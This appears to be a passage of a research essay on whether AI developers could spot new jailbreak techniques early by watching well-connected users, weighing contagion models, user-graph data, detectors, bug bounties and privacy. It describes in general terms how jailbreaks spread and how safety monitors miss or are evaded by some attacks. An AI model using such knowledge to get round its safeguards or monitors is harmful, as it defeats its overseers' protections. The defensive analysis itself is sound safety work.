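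In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola assigned 1,528 volunteers to online health communities and tracked who signed up for a forum after their contacts did. About 54 per cent of people signed up in clustered networks, where a person's contacts tended to know one another, and 38 per cent did in random ones. This supports the idea that repeated encouragement matters for some behaviours. The experiment can't show whether hubs adopt late, because Centola gave everyone within a network the same number of contacts.

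Jailbreaks seem closer to simple contagion. A user can test a recipe without first seeing several friends succeed. In Tensor Trust, a single successful attack was often enough for a player to reuse the text. After adjusting for other factors, Chen and colleagues found that players were less likely to reuse a text when more people had recently been using it. Complex contagion would predict the opposite, though players may have avoided popular attacks because they expected others to have defended against them.

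A user who fears losing an account may want reassurance before trying a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found that people commenting on jailbreak posts often discussed whether the jailbreak worked, and the Russian-language tutorial that Mascellino describes drew a detailed reply confirming its methods. But these readers could get reassurance from one stranger in a comment thread, without waiting for a fifth of their friends to try the jailbreak. Hubs would adopt late only if people judged a jailbreak by how common it was among their friends, and nobody has measured whether they do.

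### A test on past techniques

A developer could settle much of this question with its own logs. It would need jailbreak techniques that it can now recognise reliably, and logs from before it discovered them. No developer appears to have published such a test.

The easiest step requires no user graph. For each technique, the developer finds the earliest public post and counts the users who had already tried the technique. If the count is usually a few dozen, a group of 10,000 sensors could hardly ever have helped, and there is no point in going further. If it is usually several thousand, the private phase is long enough to be worth studying.

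Next, the developer compares the growth of each technique among sensors and controls. Drawing actual samples would be wasteful, since a technique with 5,000 users out of 100 million would have an average of half a user in a sample of 10,000. The developer can use everybody instead:

1. Take the user graph as it stood before the technique appeared, so that links people formed by sharing the technique don't count. Keep only users with at least one link.
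2. For the control curve, calculate the share of these users who had tried the technique by each day.
3. For the sensor curve, do the same, but weight each user by their chance of being picked as a random contact. This is the score that was 4 for Ana and a quarter for each of her friends.
4. Measure the exposure ratio while the technique is still rare, and how many days earlier the sensor curve reaches a given share.

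If the curves coincide, contact sampling would not have given earlier warning of that technique. If the sensor curve is ahead, the developer still has to rule out that sensors are simply heavier users. It can start with the shuffling test from the hashtag study. Because that test can be too strict, the developer should also compare sensors with users who have as many conversations but fewer contacts.

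A lead that passes these checks is still only indirect evidence of contagion. The developer could test for copying more directly by adapting the comparison that Chen and colleagues used. For each user, it would measure how often they try a technique within a week of a contact trying it. It would then compare that rate with the same user's rate for techniques that were equally common at the time but that none of their contacts had tried. A large difference would suggest that techniques spread along the visible links, or at least that linked people learn of them from the same places.

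The choice of techniques could bias this analysis. A developer that learned of most of them from public posts would have a sample dominated by broadcasts, and might wrongly conclude that sensors are useless. It should therefore separately analyse the techniques it found through its own monitoring or private reports. The sample will still lack techniques the developer never found, and those may be the ones whose users were most careful to share them only with friends.

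## What developers know about who is connected to whom

Premise 3 also requires the developer to see the links through which jailbreaks spread, or at least links in which the same people tend to have high degree. No developer appears to have publicly described its user graph. The companies describe records of several kinds of tie in their help pages and privacy policies, but they seldom say how many users each kind covers.

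### Shared conversations

The most relevant record is probably of shared conversations, since these can carry the jailbreak itself. Most large chatbots let users turn a conversation into a web link. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone with a link created from a personal account can view the conversation, and that continuing it creates a private copy in the recipient's account. OpenAI could therefore record a tie between the creator and each account that made a copy, but it doesn't say whether it does. The data that users can export about their shared links includes titles and ID numbers but no recipients.

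Users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, now share chats by email invitation unless they choose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, recipients must sign in with the invited address, so Anthropic knows who the sender and recipient are. But an invitation is a poor way to pass on a jailbreak discreetly. The recipient sees the sender's name and cannot continue the chat, and pasting the text into a messaging app would be easier. Public links reveal less about the sender's contacts because people can open them without an account, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*.

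Shared links carry information one way, from creator to reader, so the developer should pick random creators and watch people who opened their links. Treating the ties as two-way could badly skew the sample. For example, if 5,000 users with no other ties open a link that someone posted on a forum, contact sampling would be about 5,000 times as likely to pick the link's creator as to pick an average user. The creator might be worth watching as a source, but has not shown a tendency to hear about things early. Ignoring links that more than about 20 accounts have opened would avoid most of this problem.

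### How far shared links travel

Several incidents in 2025 showed that a shared conversation can reach far more people than its creator intended. In August, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Some broke the company's terms of service, including one with instructions for making an illegal drug. However, Grok had published the links on its website automatically, so the number is weak evidence of how often people pass links on.

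ChatGPT users had to choose to make a shared conversation discoverable. Nolan put the number that Google indexed at over 4,500, but *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) put the ChatGPT exposure at almost 100,000. OpenAI withdrew the option, which it called a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

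The Claude incidents are better evidence of people passing links on. Anthropic said that search engines could find a shared chat only after someone had posted its link where search engines could see it, such as on a forum or social media, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). Forbes found roughly 600 Claude conversations in search results in September 2025, according to Tech2's *Claude's private chats turned up on Google*. If Anthropic is right, someone had publicly posted a link to each of them. A similar exposure followed in July 2026.

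Nobody has published the total number of shared links, so these counts can't show what fraction become public. They do show that a link first sent to a friend can later reach the public. The developer would then have a record of who created the link but might know few of the people who read it.

### Group chats

A group chat records ties more directly, because the developer can see every member. OpenAI began testing group chats in four countries on 13 November 2025 and announced a worldwide release a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes invitation links for up to 20 people, which any member could pass on. Members created profiles and could see who else was in the chat.

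OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that nobody could create or join a group chat from 9 July 2026, and that existing chats would become read-only. OpenAI may therefore have less than eight months of group-chat records, which will become less useful as friendships change and new users arrive.

Even with a current record, contact sampling would have no advantage if the chats were separate, for the same reason that it has none with separate companies. It helps when chats overlap. If two five-person chats share one member, Eve, contact sampling picks her two times in nine, compared with one in nine for random sampling. That bias is useful if people who belong to several communities carry techniques from one to another, as the 2023 jailbreak data suggest.

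A jailbreak typed into a group chat would be visible to every member at once, but people who share jailbreaks have little reason to do so in a chat that OpenAI runs. Many ordinary users would be missing from group chats too. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* reported at the launch that most people had so far preferred to talk to AI alone.

### Phone contacts

OpenAI also lets users upload the phone numbers in their address books. According to its page for people who don't use its services (OpenAI, 2026), the company hashes each number (converts it into a code), checks the codes against existing accounts, and stores them with a record of who uploaded them. It keeps checking in case someone with one of those numbers joins later. The company therefore holds information about users' ties to people who have never had an account, although it does not receive those people's names.

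The feature is optional. OpenAI (2026) tells users that it deletes the contact list after matching but may keep the coded numbers to support suggestions and notifications. It gives no fixed period for keeping them. Users can follow a matched contact, who may follow them back. Those follows would be a second, more deliberate kind of tie.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June, lists contact data for finding people's contacts, but not for preventing misuse. It does list usage data for preventing misuse, and defines usage data to include "the people with whom you interact". Even if OpenAI has both kinds of data, it may not be permitted to use either to choose whom to monitor.

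Optional uploading can also create a false friendship paradox. Suppose 10 per cent of users upload their contacts, and any two users who know each other have each other's numbers. The developer sees all of an uploader's ties to other users, but only a non-uploader's ties to uploaders.

1. If the control member is not an uploader, every visible contact is an uploader.
2. If the control member is an uploader, about one visible contact in ten is an uploader.
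3. Nine in ten control members are not uploaders, so the share of uploaders in the sensor group is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91 per cent.

These sensors would appear to have about ten times as many links as other people only because they had agreed to share their contacts. A developer could avoid this by starting only from uploaders, whose lists it can see in full, and picking one contact from each list. It would still have to assume that uploaders know the same sorts of people as everyone else.

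Some friends who have each other's numbers will send each other jailbreaks, but address books also list plumbers, landlords and former colleagues, and they may leave out people who know each other only by username. A developer using address books to choose sensors could pick a plumber because hundreds of people have saved his number, even if none of them would send him a jailbreak.

### Workplaces, API customers and trusted contacts

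Developers can see from workplace accounts which users belong to the same organisation. Contact sampling based only on membership can be useless, as the earlier example of companies of 10 and 100 showed. Records of who shares conversations with whom within a company would be more informative, since some employees share with many more colleagues than others.

These records only cover connections within a company, though. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says that only members of the same workspace can open a shared link. Claude's business plans have the same default, although an administrator can allow sharing with outsiders. Administrators of ChatGPT business accounts can read members' conversations, so an employee who wanted to use a jailbreak would have good reason to use a personal account.

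A personal account with a work email address may still reveal the user's employer. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy says that such an account may be linked to the organisation's account, according to a copy published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Such a link gives the developer another record of shared employment, with the same weakness.

A developer may not know who uses its model through an API. An API lets another company build the model into its own product, so thousands of people may reach the model through one customer's account. The customer may know that two of them are friends, but the developer may see only a stream of requests. OpenAI's European policy excludes content that it processes for API customers, and xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) directed people using Grok on a customer's website to that customer's policy. These exclusions mean that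 other agreements govern the data, but the developer may still be able to read the requests. Even if it can read a jailbreak, it may have no way to tell which person typed it.

OpenAI asks some users to name someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a person the company may alert if the user appears to be at risk of suicide. Each user can name one contact, who must accept within a week. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the company uses the contact's information only to run the feature and keep it secure.

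Trusted contacts would make poor sensors even without that promise. People will tend to choose someone close who can help in a crisis, and that person may not be a likely source of jailbreaks. The phone data from Bagrow and colleagues also showed no friendship paradox for the closest contacts. Links between parents' and teenagers' accounts would have a similar problem.

### Developers with a social network or a phone system

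Meta and xAI have an advantage over developers that run only a chatbot, because they might be able to connect chatbot accounts to a large existing social network. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and xAI has the same owner as X.

Meta can't always read its users' conversations. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Questions addressed to Meta AI in a chat are an exception, as *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains. But Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that lets people use AI without giving Meta access to their requests, which are encrypted with a key that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can obtain. Engadget's *WhatsApp users can soon have private conversations with Meta AI* reports that Meta has used this system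 for an "Incognito Chat" whose messages disappear by default. Meta can't see a jailbreak typed there, even if it knows who all the user's friends are.

xAI has a more promising way to connect users to a social network. Someone who signs in to Grok with an X account can give xAI their X username and numeric ID, according to policy language quoted by ConductAtlas, and that could be enough to find their position in X's follower network. According to ConductAtlas, the October 2026 version of the policy also says that Grok uses public posts and engagement data such as follower numbers. Selecting people by follower numbers alone would favour those with large audiences, but early warning calls for people who follow many others.

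X is also a place where people announce jailbreaks, so its links are more likely to matter than those in a phone book. But X's privacy policy, not xAI's, governs the use of Grok on X, according to another clause quoted by ConductAtlas. Neither common ownership nor any of these clauses establishes that the chatbot team can query the follower network.

Google may have a richer source through its Gemini mobile apps. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists contacts and call and message logs among the data Google collects through the apps, if system permissions allow. Call logs could show how often two people talk, as well as whether they have each other's numbers. Google also collects public links and data about people's interactions with public Gemini content, so it may have information about both the person who shared a conversation and the people who opened it, at least in some cases.

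Unlike OpenAI's European policy, Google's notice gives one list of purposes for all this data, including protecting Google, its users and the public. Google deletes chats in a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can choose a different period, and Google keeps some data longer for security. The notice does not say whether Google stores a complete contact list for each Gemini user or combines these lists into a network.

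### Asking people and guessing from behaviour

A developer without suitable records could ask random users to name a friend who uses the same chatbot, much as Christakis and Fowler asked random Harvard students to name their friends. Their answers could reveal friendships on Discord, at school or anywhere else the developer's records don't cover.

Getting enough answers is difficult. Suppose the developer asks 10,000 users and 5 per cent name someone it can identify and study, giving it 500 sensors. If these sensors are three times as likely as other users to have a technique, the developer should expect its first case when about 67,000 people have it, compared with 3,300 if it had 10,000 sensors. It could ask 200,000 people to get that many, but this would make the monitoring programme very public. People who trade jailbreaks would be especially unlikely to name one another.

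The other option is to infer ties from what people do, as Angermaier and colleagues had to do with retweets on X. The sensor accounts they found this way had received an average of 56.7 million views each on their tweets, about 175 times the average for the random users.

That comparison understates the difference, because the random users' total covered almost ten years and the sensors' total covered only five months. Over the same five months, the sensors' total was about 545 times the random users'. Some of this difference came from the sensors posting more, but they also received about 80 times as many views per tweet. The check is strong evidence that the method found people with large audiences. It doesn't show that those people received information from many others, which premise 2 requires.

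A chatbot developer could look for accounts that use the same internet connection or device. OpenAI already uses IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse. Matches would reveal some households and offices, but they could also link strangers who use the same public network, and they would miss friends in different cities.

A developer could also link users who repeatedly type the same unusual prompts within a few days of each other. Such users might be friends, or they might read the same forum. The developer would need to infer the links from earlier jailbreak techniques and test them on later ones. Using the same technique for both would be circular, because the developer would be testing the network against the same spread it used to infer the links.

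### When the jailbreak travels somewhere else

Suppose a jailbreak spreads on Discord and the developer can see only phone contacts. Phone contacts can still help detect it early if people who have many of them also tend to have many of the Discord connections through which jailbreaks spread.

When the same people are linked in several ways, network researchers treat each kind of link as a layer. *Spreading processes in Multilayer Networks* (2014) distinguishes the correlation between people's degrees (their numbers of links) in two layers from the similarity of their neighbours in those layers. Contact sampling depends mainly on the degree correlation, and two layers can have the same hubs even if they have no links in common.

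The formula for the generalized friendship paradox gives the size of the benefit. Treat each person's number of Discord ties as the trait, and reach people through random phone links. Then:

sensors' average Discord degree ÷ everyone's average Discord degree = 1 + r × Vp × Vd

Here r is the correlation between phone degree and Discord degree, and Vp and Vd are the standard deviations of the two degrees, each divided by its mean. On Facebook in 2011, that ratio was about 1.5. The table uses 1.5 for both networks. It also assumes that a person's early chance of having a technique is proportional to their Discord degree and that the number of users doubles every week.

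| Correlation between phone and Discord degree | Sensors' Discord degree relative to average | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 11.9 days |
| 0.3 | 1.68 | 5.2 days |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 2.1 days |
| 0 | 1 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.78 | Sensors are 2.6 days late |

A modest correlation would therefore preserve some of the benefit, but a slightly negative one would make sensors worse than a random sample. Nobody has published the correlation for jailbreaks. It could easily be negative if the people who spend the most time in jailbreak groups have fewer phone contacts than other users.

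If a small minority of users belong to jailbreak groups, and those members average 80 phone contacts while all users average 100, a sample reached through random phone links will contain 20 per cent fewer members than a random sample of users. A developer could first check the visible links of accounts it knows have used jailbreaks. If these accounts have no more links than other users, those links are probably not much use as a proxy, though the accounts it has caught may not be typical. If the developer samples one random contact per user, it should compare each account's chance of selection instead of its number of links.

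The flu study suggests that proxies can work, but flu may have been an easy case. Students with many friends probably spend time near many people, which is also how they catch flu. There is less reason to expect someone with a full address book to have many contacts in a private Discord server.

Even a strong correlation can mislead if people react to what they hear. *Identify Influential Spreaders in Asymmetrically Interacting Multiplex Networks* (2021) simulated a disease spreading on one network while information that led people to get vaccinated spread on another. The more closely people's degrees matched across the two networks, the less accurately their position in the disease network predicted how far they would spread the disease. Similarly, well-connected users might learn about a jailbreak early but decide not to type it if they were also the first to hear that the developer was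 banning people for using it.

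## Whether sampling contacts beats the alternatives

Premise 4 is that watching the sensor group alerts the developer usefully earlier than its other methods do. If the first three premises are true and the developer can see links along which jailbreaks travel, sampling contacts helps about as much as tripling the size of a random sample. That would matter to a developer that could only study a sample, but developers already run detectors on their traffic and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. A method that covers everyone can miss 99 per cent of a technique's users and still find it before the sensor group does.

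### How large the head start should be

The earlier examples assumed that sensors are three times as likely as other users to have a technique early on. A standard model of epidemics shows where such a number could come from. Barthélemy, Barrat and colleagues, in *Velocity and hierarchical spread of epidemic outbreaks in scale-free networks*, study an infection that has the same chance of crossing any link in a given time. They assume that a person's degree is unrelated to the degrees of their contacts. The exposure ratio follows in four steps:

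1. Someone with k links has k ways to catch the infection. While cases are rare, the share of people with k links who have it is therefore k × c, where c grows over time but is the same for everyone.
2. Averaged over the control group, that share is c × mean degree.
3. Averaged over sensors reached by random links, it is c × the random-link mean, which equals mean squared degree ÷ mean degree.
4. Dividing the sensors' share by the controls' share removes c:

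exposure ratio = mean squared degree ÷ (mean degree)²

If users have 10 links on average, with a variance of 200, the mean squared degree is 10² + 200 = 300 and the exposure ratio is 300/10² = 3. A threefold increase takes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, so if use of the technique doubles every two days, the sensors' lead is about 3.2 days.

The ratio is the sensors' average degree divided by everyone's. It would have been about 3.3 on Facebook in 2011, 1.9 among the Singapore bus passengers and 1.2 in the Honduran villages. If use doubles every two days, those ratios correspond to leads of 3.5 days, 1.8 days and 14 hours. Following more than one link might raise the ratio. Lee and Jo report that in Honduras the gap in degree kept growing from friends to friends of friends and beyond. But in the model used here, a second step would add nothing, because contacts of contacts have the same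 average degree as contacts.

The ratio also changes during an outbreak. If the first few cases are random users, the ratio starts at 1. With the numbers above, the equations of Barthélemy and colleagues give a ratio of 2.5 once cases have grown fourfold and 2.9 once they have grown thirtyfold. Much later it falls, because the hubs are already infected. In simulations on networks of 10,000 nodes, the last people infected had the fewest links.

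A more unequal network raises the sensors' exposure ratio, but it can also make the technique spread so much faster that the sensors' lead shrinks. If the variance were 900 instead of 200, with the same mean and the same chance of transmission along each link, the exposure ratio would rise to 10. But use would double every 14 hours, so the lead would shrink from 3.2 days to just under two.

That result depends on hubs passing the technique to all their contacts. *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity* considers the case where everyone infects the same number of people, however many contacts they have. Hubs still catch the infection first, because more people can choose them as recipients. But they no longer speed up the spread, so a ratio of 10 would give a lead of 6.6 days. Sending a jailbreak to two or three friends is closer to this case, while posting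 it to a large group is closer to hubs passing it to all their contacts.

Exponential growth is one of the safer assumptions. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) derives it for the early stage of an outbreak even when the degrees of linked people are correlated, though the correlation changes the rate. It is less safe to assume that everyone who receives a technique is equally likely to try it. If people with twice as many links were half as likely to try what they received, the exposure ratio would be one and the sensors would have no lead.

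### Three times the sample

If the exposure ratio is 3, a random sample three times as large as the sensor group would contain just as many cases, and the developer could draw it without a user graph.

The table compares the options in a made-up case where a chatbot has 100 million users. A technique starts with one person, and the number of people who have it doubles every two days. After 20 days about 1,000 people have it, or 1 in 100,000 users.

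| Whom the developer watches | Expected cases on day 20 | Chance of at least one case by then | Day on which it should expect its first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 controls | 0.5 | 39% | 22 |
| 50,000 sensors | 1.5 | 78% | 19 |
| 150,000 controls | 1.5 | 78% | 19 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0 |

These figures assume that growth is steady, that the exposure ratio stays at 3, that everyone who has the technique types it into the chatbot, and that the developer recognises every case it sees. The last assumption especially favours full-coverage monitoring, which has to rely on a detector that uses little compute.

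But even a very bad detector could do better than the sensors. The sensor group contains, on average, 1.5 of the 1,000 people using the technique, or 0.15 per cent. A detector running on everyone's conversations will find more cases than a perfect study of the sensors if it recognises more than that share of users. One that recognised 1 per cent should find its first case on day 13, six days before the sensors would. Similarly, waiting for tip-offs works better than watching 50,000 sensors if more than about 1 in 670 of the people who have a technique would report it.

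Sensors may also cost more to study. In the hashtag study, they posted 2.8 times as much as controls. If chatbot sensors had 2.8 times as many conversations, studying 50,000 of them would cost as much as studying 140,000 controls, and nearly all of the advantage would disappear. If sensors and controls each cost a dollar to study (another made-up number), 50,000 sensors would cost $100,000 less than 150,000 controls. Sampling sensors would then save money only if the developer could build a user graph and keep it up to date for less than that.

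A lead of 1.6 doublings is still useful to a developer that has nothing better. If the developer needs five days to block a technique after finding the first case, about 3,800 people would have it by then had sensors raised the alarm, compared with 11,300 had controls raised it. While growth is exponential, this threefold difference doesn't depend on how long the fix takes. Most of it is lost if somebody posts the technique publicly before the fix is ready.

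### Recognising a case

Suppose the close study wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, and each user has one conversation. On day 20, the 50,000 sensors would produce about 50 false flags and 1.5 real ones. A control group would produce the same 50 false flags and only 0.5 real ones, so contact sampling helps, but about 97 per cent of the sensors' flags would still be false. If each sensor had 20 conversations instead, they would produce about 1,000 false flags.

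Analysts therefore need to group flags by technique. A nurse asking about overdoses and a novelist writing a kidnapping scene might both trigger a detector, but their conversations have little in common. If fifty people use variants of one jailbreak, their conversations will look alike, and software can find such clusters, as Anthropic's Clio does for general patterns of use.

Grouping favours full coverage, because one or two cases aren't enough to form a cluster. If analysts needed five similar conversations to notice one, the sensors would supply them on day 23, when about 3,300 people had the technique. Full coverage would produce far more noise, with 100,000 false flags from 100 million conversations. But even if analysts therefore needed 100 similar flags, and the detector caught only 10 per cent of uses, they would have those flags on day 20, three days before the sensors supplied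 five conversations.

### Detectors and unfamiliar techniques

The comparison now depends on how well detectors recognise techniques that were not in their training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* studied this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from 2023. A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

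Retraining the detector each week on fresh human labels would fix this, but having people label every conversation would cost far too much. The researchers instead retrained the detector each week on its own labels for that week's conversations. At a setting that flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, this cut the overall share of missed jailbreaks from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, as good as retraining with human labels. Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, but it also needed enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, and let the detector flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, the self-trained detector caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than one they never retrained.

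A detector that learns from its own labels could easily go on missing a technique unlike anything it knows. For such cases the researchers built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It looks at what a suspected jailbreak does instead of how it is worded:

1. It selects conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
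3. The system combines that text with ten other harmful requests and tries them on a small model.
4. If the answers fall into at least five different categories of harm, it flags the text as a reusable jailbreak.

On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while flagging 1 per cent of harmless requests. The retrained detector did better. But active monitoring did better on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 51 per cent of one kind and 79 per cent of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10 and 14 per cent.

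Even the lower of those figures is far above the 0.15 per cent that full coverage needs to beat 50,000 sensors. But both are averages over dozens of attack texts, so a detector that catches 10 per cent overall might catch every use of a few techniques and no uses of the rest. *JailbreaksOverTime* argues that missing the first use of a jailbreak matters little, because a detector will probably catch a later one if many people adopt it. That is right if the detector misses uses at random, but not if it misses them because of something they all share, since later uses are then as hard to catch as the first.

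The study covers only reusable jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and it assumes that attackers are not trying to evade the detector. Its data are three years old, and both attacks and detectors have changed since then.

More recent work suggests that detectors have become good but still miss some attacks. Alfano and colleagues used attacks recorded by an outside testing system to test a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The monitor cut the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still escaped it. The attacking system received no feedback from the monitor, so a person who could keep adjusting an attack until it passed might evade the monitor more often.

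*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives a less optimistic view from a working product, a guardrail run by the security company Sangfor. It says that new jailbreak techniques are so varied that automatic detection is unreliable. The company's defenders collect new techniques from customer feedback, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. They describe each one and add at least 30 examples, which an AI agent uses to generate training data. This supports the view that detectors have blind spots, but Sangfor fills them with information from outside its traffic, and the paper's account of how the company finds techniques doesn't include sampling users.

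### What developers already do

A sensor group would have to improve on the monitoring that Anthropic has publicly described. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. The company also runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards, when no user is waiting for a reply, partly to find jailbreaks that people are using in practice. Sensors would have a similar purpose under the proposal.

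Monitoring of this kind used to be expensive. In Anthropic's tests, its first generation of blocking classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that they raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. At that price, a developer might well have preferred to study a sample. The newer two-stage design removes much of the reason for sampling, because a cheap detector selects what the expensive one checks.

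According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's most capable models need safeguards that work over a stored window of use, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets that window at 30 days for business customers who previously had nothing stored, with some exceptions. The stored data also lets a developer with one confirmed example of a technique, from any source, search the past month for other uses of it. If use doubles every two days, that month covers 15 doublings. Such a search would usually find the early users, even if the developer had not been watching any of them beforehand.

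#### Reports from outside

Anthropic also pays people to report jailbreaks. In 2025 the rewards for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Firms it hired watched public forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. When it later redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Government testers also find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how they used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company then used to improve its defences. Jailbreaks found this way may never have reached malicious users, in which case monitoring users could not have found them sooner.

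Companies have also begun to cooperate. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has promised to tell government agencies about significant jailbreaks. A warning from another company can reach a developer before anyone has used the technique on the developer's own platform.

With reports, as with full coverage, every user of a technique is a possible source. If each of 1,000 users had a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 86 per cent, compared with a 78 per cent chance that 50,000 sensors contained a case. Nobody has published the real reporting rate. It is probably much lower among people who use a jailbreak to commit crimes, whom a developer most wants to find.

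In its 2025 report, Anthropic thought it unlikely that someone would get an effective universal jailbreak privately from another person, which is the case sensors are meant for. It reasoned that the jailbreak's owners would have to find it well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly did, and then all keep it from the company. This argument is reasonable for a jailbreak that takes experts dozens of hours to find and earns a large reward, but weaker for techniques that earn no reward. People can also sometimes keep jailbreaks secret. In 2023, a Discord group kept a family of them off other platforms for more than 100 days.

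#### From one example to a fix

Finding many cases matters less than it used to, because a developer can build a defence from very few. Anthropic's report describes using a language model to write variations on a reported jailbreak, then training a new classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its safeguards. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11 to 0.53 per cent.

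Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days. The company expected to deal with many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but to need weeks or months for those that exposed a deeper flaw. This partly supports sampling, since a single case among the sensors would be enough to start work if analysts recognised it. The 3.2-day lead in the example is also similar in length to many of the fixes, so it could make a difference if no other method had found the technique.

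But fixes can also disrupt harmless use, so the developer needs to know that a technique is dangerous before acting. In the same test, the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on one set of advanced biology questions. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted more ordinary coding. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic adjusted another classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests. One or two odd conversations among the sensors would seldom justify a change that affects millions of people.

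Developers also have to check outsiders' claims. When the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak appeared on X, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. The company could assess the claim because it was public. When a jailbreak spreads privately among friends, nobody announces it, and the developer has to detect it from conversations alone.

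### Where contacts could still help

Contact information may be most useful for deciding which flagged conversations people read first. Human review is slow and expensive, and a detector tuned to catch unfamiliar techniques will flag far more conversations than analysts can read. But the detector's own output can also be used to rank conversations, so contact information would have to improve on that ranking.

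Suppose the detector flags 9 per cent of the uses of a new technique and 1 per cent of everything else. A flag then makes a conversation nine times as likely to contain the technique as one without any screening, in round numbers, while coming from a sensor makes it three times as likely. On day 20 of the earlier example, with one conversation per user, analysts who read 50,000 conversations should find:

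| Which 50,000 conversations they read | Expected cases |
|---|---|
| Random ones | 0.5 |
| Random ones from sensors | 1.5 |
| Random flagged ones | 4.5 |
| Flagged ones from sensors | About 13 |

A poor detector therefore works better than sampling contacts, but combining the two works better still. The last row assumes that the detector works equally well on everyone and that well-connected users are no more likely to trigger false flags. The combined method would also need about five million sensors to produce 50,000 flagged conversations. That isn't an obstacle if the detector already runs on everyone, since the developer would only change the order in which analysts read its flags.

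The case for contact sampling is stronger when the detector flags no uses of a technique at all. The developer can then find the technique in its traffic only by studying unflagged conversations, and it has to choose which ones. Anthropic's rules for stored business data bar staff from reading conversations by default, and the company's example of an exception is a conversation that its systems have flagged. A large language model would therefore probably do the study, perhaps by looking for harmful answers as active monitoring does. If running that model on every conversation is too expensive, using sensors makes the budget go about three times as far. As the model gets cheaper, the developer can cover more of its users, and choosing them carefully helps less.

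Sensors would therefore give the first warning for only a fairly narrow set of techniques. Such a technique would have to evade the lightweight detector almost every time, go almost entirely unreported, and spread privately to hundreds or thousands of people along links the developer can see. Some techniques may meet all of these conditions, but developers can't easily tell how many, because their records don't include techniques that escape their other methods. A trial on a small random sample would give some idea. If close study of unflagged conversations kept turning up techniques that no other method had found, a larger sensor group would be worth testing.

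Comparing sensors with controls can also show how a technique is spreading, which a bug report or a classifier usually can't. If the technique is moving between friends, the contacts of known users are worth checking, and there may be time to prepare a fix before the technique becomes public. If it came from a broadcast, the developer should look for the post and assume that anyone might have the technique.

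But the developer doesn't need a sensor group to make this comparison. Once it can recognise a technique, it can look up how many links the known users have. In the example, ten random users would average 10 links, give or take about 4.5. If the technique spreads by contagion, its first ten users should average nearly 30. A good detector covering all users could therefore distinguish contagion from random adoption within about a week of the first use, whereas a divergence alarm that needed five cases among 50,000 sensors would not go off until day 23. The developer would still have to rule out that the early users were simply its most active ones.

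## Being watched because of whom one knows

Premise 5 is that watching people because of their position in a network is acceptable. The case against it has four parts:

1. The developer picks a sensor because of a tie to another user, and not because of anything the sensor has done.
2. In many cases the sensor never told the developer about that tie. Somebody else did.
3. People with many contacts come under scrutiny more often than people with few.
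4. It is wrong to study someone's private conversations on these terms unless that person has agreed, or the need is serious and nothing less intrusive would meet it.

If all four claims are right, a developer that wants to sample contacts must get consent or show a serious need. The first three describe how the method works, so most of the disagreement will be about the fourth.

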